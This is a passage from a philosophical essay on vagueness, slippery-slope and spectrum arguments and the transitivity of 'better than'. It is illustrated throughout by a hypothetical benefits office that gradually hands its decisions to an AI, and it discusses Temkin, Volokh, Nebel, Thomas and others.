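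Another approach allows truth to come in degrees. "People are in charge" might be true to degree 0.9 at stage 10, 0.5 at stage 50 and 0.1 at stage 90. In a standard version of this logic, an "if … then" statement falls short of full truth by the amount that truth drops from its first half to its second. Here truth drops by 0.01 at each step, so each of the 100 statements "if people are in charge at this stage, they are in charge at the next" is 0.99 true. This explains well why the tolerance principle is tempting. Each use of it is almost fully true, but over 100 steps the shortfalls add up to 1, so "people are in charge" is true to degree 0 at stage 100.

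The numbers themselves are harder to defend. It isn't clear why stage 50 should get 0.5 and not 0.6. It also isn't clear that a single scale can rank every arrangement. In one office, an AI might decide all the cases while people hear the appeals. In another, people might decide all the cases with no appeals. It is far from obvious whether "people are in charge" is truer of the first office or the second.

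Zardini (2008), in *Living on the Slippery Slope*, holds that a vague word draws no boundary between neighbouring cases, an idea the other three accounts give up. Zardini argues instead that the fault lies in chaining the inferences together. Each inference from one stage to the next is valid, but a chain of valid inferences is not always a valid argument.

Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, explains this in terms of reasons. At stage 10, anyone can look at the office and see that people are in charge, without relying on the sorites argument. As the handovers continue, such independent reasons weaken and eventually disappear. Suppose the last one is at stage 45. The tolerance principle provides a reason to accept that people are in charge at stage 46. But that claim rests only on an inference, and on Zardini's account such a claim cannot support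 another one. There is therefore no reason to accept that people are in charge at stage 47, and at stage 50 the sensible response is to withhold judgement. At stage 90, anyone can see by looking at the office that people are not in charge.

People prove anything complicated by chaining inferences, so restricting this is a serious drawback. Asgeirsson's explanation also relies on a *last* stage with independent reasons, which looks like another sharp boundary, although Asgeirsson describes it as a simplification. Zardini restricts the transitivity of "follows from", and someone could accept that restriction without doubting that "better than" is transitive.

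Philosophers have not settled which of these accounts is right. In *A generic solution to the Sorites paradox*, Bobzien (2024) offers a solution meant to be compatible with several of them, including epistemicism and supervaluationism. People who run a benefits office do not have to wait for an answer, because none of the four accounts supports the conclusion that people are in charge at stage 100.

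A further difficulty arises if an inspector visits the office after each handover and must say whether people are still in charge. She says yes at first and must say no by the end, so she has to switch somewhere, even though the office looks almost identical to her just before and just after the switch. The philosopher Diana Raffman suggested in 1994 that a switch like this also changes how people classify the cases just before it. If the inspector first says no at stage 56, she may now feel that people were not in charge at stages 53, 54 and 55 either, although she said at the time that they were. If Raffman is right, people who judge the office as they go may recognise the loss of control only in hindsight.

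### What the missing boundary does not show

Nobody can say to the millimetre where Mount Everest ends, but a farmer in the valley is clearly not on it. Stage 0 and stage 100 can likewise be different without a clear boundary between them. No one can supply an exact boundary for any vague word, including "bald", yet people do go bald. So a minister can't conclude that people are still in control just because no one can say when they lost it.

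The lack of a sharp boundary is not an objection to step 1 either, because people are clearly in charge at stage 1, whatever we say about stage 50.

Even with an exact boundary, the office would not know when to stop. On the invented curve used earlier, the best stage is 25, where people are still clearly in charge, and by stage 50 all the gains are gone. If the office continued while people were arguably still in charge, it could reach stage 70, which has a value of minus 28. "Better than" may also be vague, but that is a separate problem.

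### Two kinds of slippery slope

People who make a slippery-slope argument oppose a harmless-looking practice because they think it leads to a bad one. In *Which slopes are slippery?*, Williams (1995) says the central question is what they mean by a "natural progression" from one to the other. He distinguishes two types of argument. In a *horrible result* argument, the objection is to what lies at the bottom of the slope. Williams's example is the fear that if the law allows experiments on fertilised human eggs for a limited period, it will allow longer and longer periods, until scientists are experimenting on developed embryos. In an *arbitrary result* argument, the objection is to the slope itself, because any stopping place on it would be arbitrary.

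Arbitrariness alone is a weak objection to a limit. Asgeirsson describes an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in which the law requires the state to prosecute defendants "within a reasonable time". In a row of identical defendants, each of whom has waited one day longer than the last, a court must at some point try one and release the next, although a single day seems to make no difference. Endicott argues that replacing the vague phrase with an exact number of days might not help, because the number could be out of line with the reasons for having the law. Few people would conclude from this that the state should stop holding trials. A rule that let the office hand over 40 kinds of decision but not 41 would be arbitrary to the same small extent, and could still be much better than no limit.

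The horrible result argument depends on why the result is supposed to follow. In the purely verbal version, it follows because nobody can draw a line. If handing over one kind of decision is permissible, the argument goes, so is handing over the next. Handing over all 100 kinds is not permissible, so handing over the first can't be either. This is the sorites again, except that the critic keeps the tolerance principle and rejects the starting point.

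Asgeirsson shows that this argument proves too much. Officials at stage 0 already use calculators and search databases, and small changes could lead from there to stage 100, so the same reasoning would make it wrong to let them use a calculator. Almost any permissible practice could turn into an impermissible one through enough small changes, so a critic who reasons like this has to conclude that nothing is permissible. Choosing a different theory of vagueness doesn't help the critic, because a purely verbal slope requires both the tolerance principle and an unlimited chain of inferences, and every serious solution to the sorites gives up at least one of them.

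In the causal version, the first step makes the horrible result more likely. As Hugh LaFollette describes the argument in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, a step that is not wrong in itself is wrong because, given what people and institutions are like, it will probably lead to something that is. Asgeirsson thinks such arguments can succeed because they rely mainly on evidence about likely consequences. They do not depend on the tolerance principle, so its failure does not weaken them.

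The strength of a causal argument depends on probabilities. On the invented curve, stage 1 is worth 0.98 and stage 100 is worth minus 100. Suppose the office will stay at stage 0 if it refuses the first handover, and will either stop at stage 1 or slide all the way to stage 100 if it accepts. Accepting is then a mistake if the chance of sliding is more than about 1 percent. But if an office that doesn't slide would stop at stage 25, which is worth 12.5, accepting is worthwhile unless the chance of sliding is above 11 percent. People who agree on the value of every stage can therefore disagree about the first handover because they expect different things to happen afterwards.

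### How one handover can lead to the next

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh studied what might raise this chance in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision that someone finds appealing makes it materially more likely that *other people* will later make one that this person opposes. The reference to other people answers the common objection that a society able to stop now will also be able to stop later, because the voters who decide later may want different things from those who would like to stop.

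Some slippery slopes work by lowering costs. Volokh imagines a city that is considering street cameras. Of its voters, 20 percent want no cameras, 20 percent (the moderates) want cameras without face recognition or a permanent archive, and 60 percent want cameras with both. In each of the two groups that want cameras, 30 percent think they are too expensive. A proposal for the full system would therefore fail with 42 percent of the vote, but basic cameras would pass with 56 percent because the moderates who accept the cost would also vote for them. A few years later, the city already owns the cameras, so the objection about cost disappears and the full system passes with 60 percent. By voting for basic cameras, the moderates helped bring about the system they wanted to avoid, even though nobody changed their mind about surveillance.

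The benefits office could slide in the same way. To let an AI check incomes, it has to digitise its files and connect them to tax and bank records. Once it has paid for that, adding an AI that looks for fraud costs little more. Checking an income is clearly different from accusing someone of fraud, but that does not help much. Volokh argues that it matters whether other people are likely to draw the line there, not whether anyone can.

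A decision can also change who has political power. In another of Volokh's examples, half the voters own guns and 80 percent of them oppose a total handgun ban, while only 25 percent of the others do. The ban fails, with 52.5 percent against it. Then a law that makes guns harder to buy gradually reduces gun owners to 40 percent of voters. Opposition to the ban falls to 47 percent, again without anyone changing their mind. In the office, the officials who do the work are the most likely to resist the next handover, and each handover leaves fewer of them. Meanwhile, the companies that supply the AI have more to spend on lobbying.

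Adopting a policy may also change attitudes. People who lack the time to study a policy often take its existence as evidence that it is sound, and Volokh expects this to happen most in subjects that seem complicated enough to need experts. He also suggests that winning a vote makes a movement look stronger, so politicians are less willing to oppose it the next time. Small changes attract little attention because voters save their effort for large ones and journalists lose interest by the sixth or seventh step in a series. Journalists are therefore unlikely to report the office's 47th handover.

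Volokh's figures are invented, and they show only that such slopes can exist. He says his analysis badly needs empirical research, and that a first decision can sometimes make the next one less likely. For example, a benefits system that wrongly cut off thousands of people might turn voters against further automation for years. He also doesn't think the risk of a slope should always be decisive, since every society has to allow some police searches and some limits on speech.

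People who fear a slippery slope may reject a useful first step to avoid a last step that they could have prevented in another way. Volokh suggests that a secure constitutional right can help prevent this. If claimants had a guaranteed right of appeal to a person, cautious voters could let an AI check forms without worrying so much about stage 100.

Such a guarantee will usually contain vague words, so the verbal slope can contribute to the causal one. Volokh describes how judges extend a vague rule slightly beyond earlier cases, each time believing they are only applying it, until it covers cases that no court would have accepted at the start. Suppose the law requires "meaningful human review" of every decision to stop a payment. A court accepts a system in which an official spends ten minutes on each file. The next system allows nine minutes, which is hardly different, and some years later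 the official is approving a file every few seconds. The sorites argument can't prove that this is still meaningful review, but judges who reason as if it could may still allow the office to reach stage 100.

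## Spectrum arguments: could "better than" run in a circle?

A *spectrum argument* presents a series in which each item seems better than the one before, yet the last seems worse than the first. It concerns comparisons, whereas a sorites argument concerns whether a word such as "heap" or "in charge" applies. Some philosophers think such series show that "better than" can run in a circle. If they are right, every handover in the benefits office could be a real improvement, leaving no bad step to find, and the result could still be worse than the start.

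### From torture to a mosquito bite

Temkin asks audiences two questions. The first is whether it is better to suffer a pain for a certain time or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone chooses the shorter pain. The second is which of two very long lives is better. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, which the person later forgets. The other has sixteen bites a month and no torture. Nearly everyone prefers the life without torture, however long the lives last. Temkin has asked thousands of people and estimates that over 95 percent give the usual answer to each question.

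The two answers conflict once a series of pains connects them. The argument needs three claims:

1. A slightly milder pain that lasts twice as long is worse.
2. A series of small steps leads from torture to mild discomfort.
3. Lifelong mild discomfort is better than two years of torture.

A life with two years of torture is better than a life with four years of slightly milder torture, which is better than a life with eight years of pain slightly milder than that. The series continues, with slightly milder pain lasting twice as long each time, until the last life contains nothing more painful than one extra mosquito bite a month over a vast stretch of time. Each life is worse than the one before it, so by transitivity the last is worse than the first. But the last life is better than the first, because it contains only mild discomfort and the first contains torture. Anyone who accepts both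 the step-by-step comparisons and this final one has to give up transitivity.

Temkin credits the first argument of this kind to Stuart Rachels, who developed it in 1993 in an undergraduate thesis at Oxford. In the version Rachels (1998) published, the series starts with one year of agony, moves to 100 years of slightly less intense pain, then to 10,000 years, and ends with mild pain that lasts for 10^50 years. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, traces examples with roughly this structure to the economist Roy Harrod in 1936, although Harrod did not use them to argue against transitivity.

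Nobody can imagine 10^50 years of anything, and Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, argues that we should trust our reactions only to series that fit into something like a normal life. If the duration starts at two years and doubles at each step, it reaches 64 years after five steps, which is very few for getting from torture to a mosquito bite. Temkin suggests that seven might be enough, since seven two-inch steps lead from a very short man to a very tall one. Voorhoeve replies that Temkin gives no reason to think pain works like height.

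Other versions avoid such long lives. Handfield (2014), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, gives a series of twelve fairly ordinary miseries, running from a month of excruciating torture through food poisoning, bad flu, migraine and a bee sting to a mosquito bite that itches for years. Temkin also spreads harm over people instead of time. In the first outcome, ten people suffer the most severe depression. In the next, fifty suffer a slightly less severe one, and so on up to an enormous population who feel rather down once a month.

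### Standards that change with the comparison

Temkin thinks this happens because people apply different standards to different pairs. When two pains are almost equally intense, people roughly multiply intensity by duration. If torture has an intensity of 100, two years of it come to 200, while four years at an intensity of 98 come to 392, which is clearly worse. When people compare torture with mosquito bites, they don't multiply. A thousand years of mosquito bites at an intensity of 1 come to 1,000, five times the total for two years of torture. Most people still think the torture is worse, because it would devastate a life and the bites would not.

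He contrasts two views of value. On the *internal aspects view*, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. Each outcome could then have a score, and "better than" would be transitive because "higher than" is transitive for numbers. On the *essentially comparative view*, which factors matter, or how much they matter, can depend on what we compare the outcome with. The same outcome may then have different values in different comparisons, so "better than" need not be transitive.

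In a review of Temkin's book, the philosopher Richard Kraut illustrates this with three baseball teams. Team A always beats B because of its pitching, B always beats C because of its batting, and C always beats A because of its strategy. If the better of two teams is the one that always beats the other, the ranking runs in a circle. The circle doesn't involve a mistake, because pitching matters most in one matchup and strategy in another.

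Temkin used to conclude that "better than" is not transitive. He now claims only that transitivity and the three claims about pain cannot all be true, and that giving up any of them would have serious drawbacks. He compares himself to a juggler who has to drop a ball but snatches back each one as it falls. Some economists and utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, accept that enough mosquito bites would be worse than two years of torture. Temkin finds this hard to believe. The same reasoning would allow an innocent person to suffer years of agony as long as enough other people each got one lick of a lollipop.

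He may be too confident that nearly everyone shares his judgements. Voorhoeve knows of only one relevant study, which concerned series that spread harms and benefits over many people. Only a minority of its participants accepted both principles that lead to the circle.

### A spectrum of control

Temkin notes that the pattern can also arise with political freedom. In one outcome, a few people lose an important freedom. In the next, far more people lose a slightly less important one, which seems worse. After enough steps, almost everyone faces a trivial restriction, which seems better than the first outcome.

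A series closer to the benefits office trades people's control for convenience, meaning whatever the AI makes quicker, cheaper or easier. It is the mirror image of the pain series, since each step seems better and the end seems worse. The matching claims are:

1. Slightly less control with much more convenience is better.
2. A series of small losses leads from full control to hardly any.
3. Full control with little convenience is better than hardly any control with any amount of convenience.

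The early steps support the first of these. A claimant who waits eight weeks for a decision would gladly let a machine check whether her form is complete if that cut the wait to four. Voorhoeve and Binmore's *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* describes the general form of such cases, which include Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. An action brings a significant benefit with a negligible drawback, so repeating it always seems reasonable, but after many repetitions the drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

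The trade looks much less attractive when little control is left, partly because there is a limit to how much convenience it can add. Suppose each handover halves a claimant's remaining wait. The first saves four weeks, the tenth saves 79 minutes and the twentieth saves less than five seconds. All 100 handovers together can't save more than the original eight weeks. The pain series has no such limit, because a person in a thought experiment can always suffer for twice as long.

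Someone defending the trade could replace waiting time with money, which has no such ceiling. If a payment of £100 a week doubled at each step, it would reach about £105 million a week after twenty steps. But by then another doubling would hardly improve the claimant's life, and humans would still make 80 kinds of decision. Handing over ten kinds at a time would let the increases in payment cover more of the decisions, but the losses of control would no longer be small.

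Each loss of control may also matter more when less control remains, as on the invented curve used earlier. People with little control are less able to make the AI deliver the convenience it promises. In the thought experiment we can stipulate that payments double, but claimants at stage 95 would have to trust that this would happen.

One could argue the opposite, that someone who controls only 3 kinds of decision out of 100 has already lost most of the benefit of control and might as well take the money. This is plausible if the remaining decisions are trivial, such as choosing the colour of a form, but not if they include whether to dismiss the AI. So whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which powers people have left, as well as how many.

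The comparison with pain is safest for a series that stops a little short of stage 100, where no control is left. The pain series stops at mild discomfort. If it continued to zero pain, its last step would break the pattern, because no length of painless life is worse than a year with a hangnail. Similarly, someone who would accept a little less control for enough convenience at every earlier stage need not accept having none at all.

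Some people believe that no amount of convenience could make up for losing nearly all control. Knutsson describes a similar view about whole lives, on which some number of rich lives, with knowledge, purpose and freedom, is better than any number of lives with only minor pleasures. People who hold the view about control and also accept transitivity may not realise that they must think at least one of the small losses along the way could not be made worthwhile by any amount of convenience. Suppose instead that enough convenience could make every small loss worthwhile. If the AI provides enough at each step, each stage is better than the one before, so by transitivity the last stage is better than the first, which contradicts their view.

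That can seem incredible when we look at any particular step, but we have reasons not to rely on that reaction. Voorhoeve cites studies in which people comparing two options tend to give too little weight to the respect in which the options are similar. Neighbouring stages of the office are similar in control and very different in convenience, so people will tend to neglect control. When they compare stage 0 with stage 100, the difference in control is obvious, and they may give convenience too little weight. Temkin objects that this can't explain away the pain series, since hardly anyone would accept four years of terrible pain to avoid two years of very slightly worse pain. His objection is strong for pain but weaker for control, because people know what slightly milder pain would feel like, while they have little experience of how losing a particular kind of decision affects the rest.

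Handfield adds that the claim about neighbouring items is the riskiest of the three because it combines so many judgements. The claim that torture is worse than a mosquito bite compares only two things, while a series of twelve miseries requires eleven comparisons between neighbours. The office example requires 100. If an official is 99 percent sure that each handover is an improvement, and errors are independent, she should be only about 37 percent sure that all of them are (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

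### Paying to go round in a circle

As explained earlier, the standard objection to circles is that they make people exploitable. Consider three versions of the office:

| Office | Kinds of decision people control | Wait for a payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 8 weeks |
| B | 60 | 4 weeks |
| C | 30 | 1 week |

Suppose a minister judges two offices by their waiting times when the number of kinds of decision that people control differs by fewer than 40, and by human control when it differs by more. B is then better than A, because they differ by 30 and B is faster. C is better than B for the same reason. But A is better than C, because they differ by 60 and people control more in A.

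A contractor who charges £1 million per conversion could take this minister from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. She would end up with the original office and £3 million less. Philosophers and economists call this a *money pump*.

Those who think "better than" can run in a circle reply that nobody has to behave like this minister. Temkin argues that the pump shows only that it would be irrational to keep acting on such preferences, and that people who want their lives to go well would stop before they went broke. Rachels argues that the objection depends on the assumption that a rational person always prefers what is better and acts on that preference, and that anyone who gives up transitivity should give up this assumption too.

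Handfield doesn't think this is enough, because Rachels and Temkin explain why the minister should stop paying but not where to stop. One possible rule is to take the best of the options immediately available, which leads into the pump. Another is to look at all the options and choose one that no other beats. In a circle, some other option beats each one, so this rule gives no guidance. A person choosing from a circle of pains might conclude that all choices were equally reasonable, pick at random and end up with the torture, even though the argument began from the conviction that torture is far worse than a mosquito bite.

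### Steps that never arrive

In *Defending Transitivity against Zeno's Paradox*, Voorhoeve and Binmore claim that the argument about pain is invalid. They compare it to the ancient puzzle in which Achilles seems unable to catch a tortoise because, each time he reaches the place where it was, it has moved a little further.

Suppose torture has an intensity of 100 and mild discomfort an intensity of 10. Each new pain is halfway in intensity between the previous one and mild discomfort, so the intensities run 100, 55, 32.5, 21.25 and so on, getting closer to 10 but never reaching it. Every pain in this series could be better than the slightly milder and longer pain that follows, and mild discomfort could still be better than all of them. Because the series never reaches mild discomfort, these rankings don't form a circle or violate transitivity.

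Carlson shows that a small repair is enough. The original claim is that for any pain there is *some* small reduction in intensity that a much longer duration would outweigh, which allows the reductions to keep shrinking. The repaired claim is that the same small reduction works for *every* pain. If a reduction of 1 always works, the series gets from 100 to 10 in 90 steps. Carlson finds the repaired claim just as plausible as the original. He adds that people can probably distinguish only a finite number of intensities, in which case the reductions couldn't shrink forever anyway.

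The Zeno objection does not apply to the benefits office. The office hands over a whole kind of decision at each step, so its steps do not shrink, and it reaches the end after 100 of them.

### Mixing the good with the bad

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) describes a series of lives that poses a problem even for people who reject transitivity. Life A contains one year of agony and enough ecstasy, say three years, to make it neither good nor bad overall. Each later life contains the same ecstasy, but the pain is slightly milder and lasts twice as long as in the life before. If the reasoning about pain is correct, each life is worse than the previous one.

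Life D has eight years of terrible pain, so it is surely bad. Life E is worse than D, so it must be bad too, and so must every life after it. The last one, Z, has only mild pain, but for more than 33 million years. The same reasoning about pain implies that A is worse than Z, because agony is worse than any amount of mild discomfort. Since Z is bad, A must be bad as well. But Nebel chose the amount of ecstasy so that A would not be bad.

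Nebel reaches this contradiction using only the principle that whatever is worse than something bad is itself bad, without assuming transitivity. A matching principle is that whatever is better than something good is itself good.

Someone who thinks "better than" can run in a circle could reject these principles. Temkin describes a series of heads in which the hair becomes a little less evenly spread at each step while the number of hairs greatly increases. Each head seems hairier than the one before, but the final head can have a bald spot six inches across. If that head isn't hairy, then something can be hairier than a hairy head without being hairy. Nebel finds this hard to accept, because whatever makes one head hairier than another should also help determine whether it is hairy.

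For value, Nebel argues from what people have reason to want. If an outcome is good, people have strong reasons to want it, and if another is better, they have even stronger reasons to want that one. It would be very odd if the better outcome were not worth wanting. Nebel admits that this is not decisive. The remaining way to avoid the conclusion is to deny that anything is good or bad, which he considers absurd.

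Suppose stage 0 of the office is good and every step is an improvement. By the principle about goodness, stage 1 is good because it is better than stage 0, stage 2 is good because it is better than stage 1, and so on up to stage 100. Someone who thinks that stage 0 is good and stage 100 is bad must therefore deny that every step is an improvement. Giving up transitivity doesn't help them. It helps only people who put both stages on the same side of the line between good and bad, for example by holding that stage 100 is good but less good than stage 0.

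### Circles and changing lists

Temkin's explanation of circles is also open to challenge. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, grants that the value of an outcome may depend on the alternatives but argues that this alone doesn't produce a circle. If value depends on the alternatives, a full comparison has to include the list of available options. For any fixed list, "better than" may be transitive. According to Handfield, Temkin's examples change the list from one comparison to the next.

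Voorhoeve imagines doctors who can save one young person from a fatal illness, cure 10,000 people of a considerable impairment, or cure several billion of a very slight one. On one view, they should cure the 10,000 rather than save the one, and cure the billions rather than the 10,000. But they should save the one rather than cure the billions, because the billions' claims are too weak to count at all when someone's life is at stake. Voorhoeve removes this apparent circle by describing the options more fully. Curing the billions when nobody is dying is better than curing the 10,000, but curing them when someone could be saved from death is worse than saving that person. If all three options are available, the doctors should cure the 10,000.

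Temkin replies that such descriptions defeat the purpose of transitivity, which is to let people find the best option by comparing two at a time without considering the rest. Voorhoeve thinks a more important purpose of transitivity is to ensure that at least one option on the list is not worse than any other.

The point about lists applies to the office. An official who approves step 60 usually has two options, to stay at stage 59 or move to stage 60. A legislature that could still choose any stage has 101 options. Stage 60 might be better than stage 59 on the short list but worse on the long one, for instance because on the long list the extra convenience counts for less than the control people could still recover. This would not make "better than" run in a circle, but it would be a mistake to apply the official's verdict to the legislature's decision.

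Circles can also arise without changing lists. The minister's ranking of offices A, B and C runs in a circle even though each comparison depends only on the features of the two offices compared. It follows the pattern of a relation that Handfield invented, in which the heavier of two objects ranks higher if they are close in height, and the taller ranks higher if they are not. Dancy (2005), in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, also suspects that Temkin's notion combines two ideas that need not go together.

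The philosopher John Broome rejects circles for a different reason. He holds that comparatives such as "taller than" are transitive as a matter of logic, so anyone who says that "better than" runs in a circle is misusing the phrase. Temkin grants that people may use "better than" in a sense that makes it transitive by definition. But he is interested in another sense, in which A is better than B if there is most reason, impartially and all things considered, to rank A above B. A definition can't settle whether that relation is transitive, because that depends on what value is like.

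Temkin seems right that a definition wouldn't end the dispute about the office. A minister who argued that stage 100 must be better than stage 0 because of the grammar of "better" would convince nobody. But Nebel points out that Temkin's sense of the word still supports the principle that whatever is better than something good is good, so changing the meaning of "better" does not remove Nebel's contradiction.

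### Choosing when every option is worse than another

People rely on transitivity whenever they choose by elimination. Temkin describes a buyer with a shortlist of seven cars who test-drives two, discards the worse one, and keeps comparing the winner with the next car until, after six comparisons, he has found the best. This works only if no discarded car is better than the final winner.

With offices A, B and C, the method's result depends on the order of comparison. If the minister compares A with B and then the winner with C, she chooses C. If she starts with A and C, she chooses B, and if she starts with B and C, she chooses A. She makes every comparison honestly by her own standards, but whoever sets the order determines which office she chooses. A supplier who wants to sell the most automated version only has to make sure that it is compared last.

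A step-by-step programme fixes the order of the stages in advance. If each stage really is better than the one before, people who compare only neighbouring stages will always favour the next handover, and they will find no reason to stop at stage 25 or any other stage. They could see that something is wrong only by comparing a late stage with an early one, and stepwise evaluation never includes that comparison.

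Kraut thinks people could cope with a circle, as they already do with choices in which nothing is uniquely best, though a circle would be more painful. Someone who finds one can avoid the money pump and rank the options by a second-best standard. Kraut also suspects that apparent circles often come from missing information. Temkin once had to decide between no fireplace, a fireplace for $800 and a double-sided one for $1,100. The $800 fireplace seemed worth having and the double-sided one seemed worth the extra $300, but $1,100 seemed too much to pay for something he would seldom use. Temkin came to think that the options themselves formed a circle. Kraut thinks it more likely that Temkin didn't know how much he would enjoy each fireplace.

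Horta (2014), in *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View*, argues that giving up transitivity doesn't solve the problem that spectrum arguments raise. People can then keep all their judgements about pairs, but someone who has to choose one option from the whole series still doesn't know which to take. In *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology*, Horta adds that there are several possible answers to that question, and that they don't depend on whether "better than" is transitive. For example, the members of a legislature could agree to choose the fastest version of the office in which people can still dismiss the AI within a year, even if they disagreed completely about whether "better than" can run in a circle.

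Even if rejecting transitivity leaves the choice unsolved, Temkin questions in *Reply to Horta* whether that makes it pointless. How the legislature must defend its choice does depend on whether "better than" is transitive. Suppose it stops at stage 40. If "better than" runs in a circle, stage 41 may have been better, and the legislature has to explain why it was right to turn down an improvement. If "better than" is transitive and stage 100 is worse than stage 0, at least one handover was not an improvement, perhaps because "better" is vague or because two neighbouring stages cannot be ranked. The legislature can then say it stopped because one of the next handovers might not have been an improvement.

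## Is there a bad step that nobody can point to?

If transitivity holds and stage 100 is worse than stage 0, some handover was not an improvement, yet no particular one stands out. One explanation is that "better than" is vague, so some handover is not an improvement, but it is indeterminate which one. Thomas (2021) calls this the vagueness view in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*

Thomas points out that comparisons are often vague, just as "good" is. Whether one head is hairier than another depends on how many hairs each has and how evenly they are spread, and nothing settles exactly how much each factor counts. "Better than" may be vague in the same way if nothing settles how much a shorter wait for a payment counts against losing a human to appeal to.

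### A sorites in disguise

Thomas's main example is an invented relation between pleasures. One pleasure *outdoes* another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. A series of pleasures could start with a short, ecstatic one. Each later pleasure would be slightly less intense and last twice as long, until the last one was barely noticeable but enormously long.

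Each pleasure seems to outdo the one before. Its total intensity is greater, because doubling the length more than makes up for a slight drop in intensity. It also seems ecstatic for at least as long, because a slight drop surely can't turn an ecstatic pleasure into one that isn't. "Outdoes" is transitive, so the last pleasure must outdo the first. That is absurd, because the last pleasure is never ecstatic.

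Total intensity rises at every step, so the only doubtful assumption is the tolerance principle for "ecstatic", the principle that a slight drop never ends ecstasy. The spectrum argument about "outdoes" is therefore an ordinary sorites argument rewritten as a series of comparisons, and it fails for the same reason.

The same thing can happen in the benefits office. Suppose one stage is better than another if it is more convenient and people did not lose control of the office in the move. Every handover makes the office more convenient, so the claim that each stage is better than the one before amounts to "if people are in charge at any stage, they are also in charge at the next". A minister who says that each handover made the office more convenient and left people in charge appears to be reporting 100 separate comparisons. But if she concludes that people are still in charge at stage 100,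 she is relying on a sorites.

"Outdoes" is a different relation from "better than", and Thomas does not claim that the two always agree. The example shows only that vagueness is the flaw in *some* spectrum arguments. Thomas connects vagueness with "better than" itself by showing that every spectrum argument is accompanied by a sorites.

In the office case, this sorites is about levels of control. A level is *super* if, no matter how convenient an office with full control is, an office at this level could be convenient enough to be better. Suppose that enough convenience can make up for any small loss of control. Then losing control of one kind of decision leaves people at a super level. If losing control of 40 kinds leaves them at a super level, so does losing control of 41, because more convenience could make up for the extra loss and "better than" is transitive. Repeating this step, we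 conclude that having no control at all is super.

Like the argument about the heap, this argument starts plausibly, moves in small steps and ends with a conclusion that many people find hard to believe. The definition of "super" uses only "better than" and logical words such as "any", so if "super" is vague, the vagueness probably comes from "better than". Thomas concedes that this is not a conclusive proof, partly because philosophers disagree about whether every argument of this form involves vagueness.

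### Nearly true at every step

On the supervaluationist account described earlier, people could be wrong about a series while being almost right about each step. The acceptable minimums for being in charge again range from 30 to 70 kinds of case decided by officials. Suppose that any stage where people are in charge is better than any stage where they are not, and that when two stages are alike in this respect, the more convenient one is better.

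Under each of the 41 acceptable minimums, only the handover that takes officials below the minimum is a loss. Each handover from the 31st to the 71st is therefore an improvement under 40 of the 41 minimums, and the other 59 are improvements under all of them. But the claims that all 100 handovers are improvements and that stage 100 is better than stage 0 are both false under every minimum.

Thomas calls a statement *nearly true* if it holds on nearly all acceptable ways of making its words exact. People may find it hard to tell these statements from true ones, which would explain why every handover looks like an improvement. Nearly true statements are also fairly safe to reason with if the chain of reasoning is short. For example, stage 35 is better than stage 30 on 36 of the 41 minimums, but stage 70 is better than stage 30 on only one.

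Some philosophers prefer to work with degrees of truth. On that approach, according to Knutsson (2021) in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, a common type of spectrum argument is valid under several strong forms of transitivity but not under weaker ones. Knutsson tentatively finds almost all the forms that keep it valid intuitively problematic.

All this assumes that the harm comes in one sudden drop, when people stop being in charge. If the harm builds up gradually, as on the invented curve used earlier, far less is indeterminate. Suppose nobody can say exactly how much control matters, so we can multiply the loss of agency on that curve by any weight from 0.625 to 1.25. Stage 100 is worse than stage 0 whichever weight we use. Value peaks at stage 40 with the lowest weight and at stage 20 with the highest. The first 20 handovers are therefore improvements on every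 weight and the last 60 are losses, so only the 20 in between are in doubt.

The general reason, Thomas notes, is that if value rises to a single peak and then falls on every way of making "better" exact, and the last stage is definitely worse than the first, then it can't be nearly true of *every* step that it is an improvement. In an office where harm builds up gradually, anyone who understands the weights can point to a bad step, such as the 80th, even though nobody can point to the first bad one.

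### Can a series of improvements be a sorites?

Some philosophers deny that vagueness has anything to do with spectrum arguments. Derek Parfit, who used such arguments to study populations of different sizes, said that a sorites relies on steps "each of which is assumed to make no difference". In a spectrum argument, each step is supposed to make things better, so he thought the standard objections to the sorites were irrelevant. Rachels made essentially the same point.

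Thomas replies that each step in the "outdoes" series also seems to be a change for the better, yet the problem with the series is clearly vagueness. The sorites about "super" even fits Parfit's description, since no single step is supposed to change whether a level of control is super.

Temkin objects that spectrum arguments run in the opposite direction from the sorites about "ecstatic". In the sorites, the pleasures become less and less intense, so it is no surprise that the last one isn't ecstatic. In a spectrum argument, each item is better than the one before, yet the last is *not* better than the first, as if pleasures became more and more intense until they were no longer ecstatic.

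The "outdoes" series has this feature too, so the feature can't show that vagueness is irrelevant. Thomas also denies that the items definitely get better at every step. The steady change is in the number of acceptable exact meanings of "better" on which an item is better than the first. In the office example with 41 minimums, stage 30 is better than stage 0 on all 41, stage 50 on 21, stage 70 on one, and stage 71 on none. So the series moves gradually from stages that are clearly better than stage 0 to stages that clearly aren't, even though each handover looks like progress on its own.

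Temkin also objects, according to Asgeirsson, that morality is not a matter of convention. People can decide by convention where baldness begins, but they can't settle a spectrum argument by making their language more precise. This is a good reason not to treat "better than" exactly like "bald". But a word can be vague even if people can't simply choose to make it precise. Thomas cites Miriam Schoenfield's argument that, if there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, moral vagueness must belong to the world and not just to words. Many philosophers doubt that the world can be vague, but Thomas observes that moral vagueness seems common.

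### Comparisons that stand on their own

Asgeirsson argues that neither Temkin's case nor Quinn's self-torturer, who accepts $10,000 for each imperceptible increase in an electric shock, is a sorites. In an ordinary sorites, people eventually have no direct reason for their judgment and can only infer it from their judgment about the item before. The self-torturer always has a direct reason, because even at the 600th setting she can see that one more increase brings $10,000 and no noticeable extra pain, without relying on what she concluded at the 599th.

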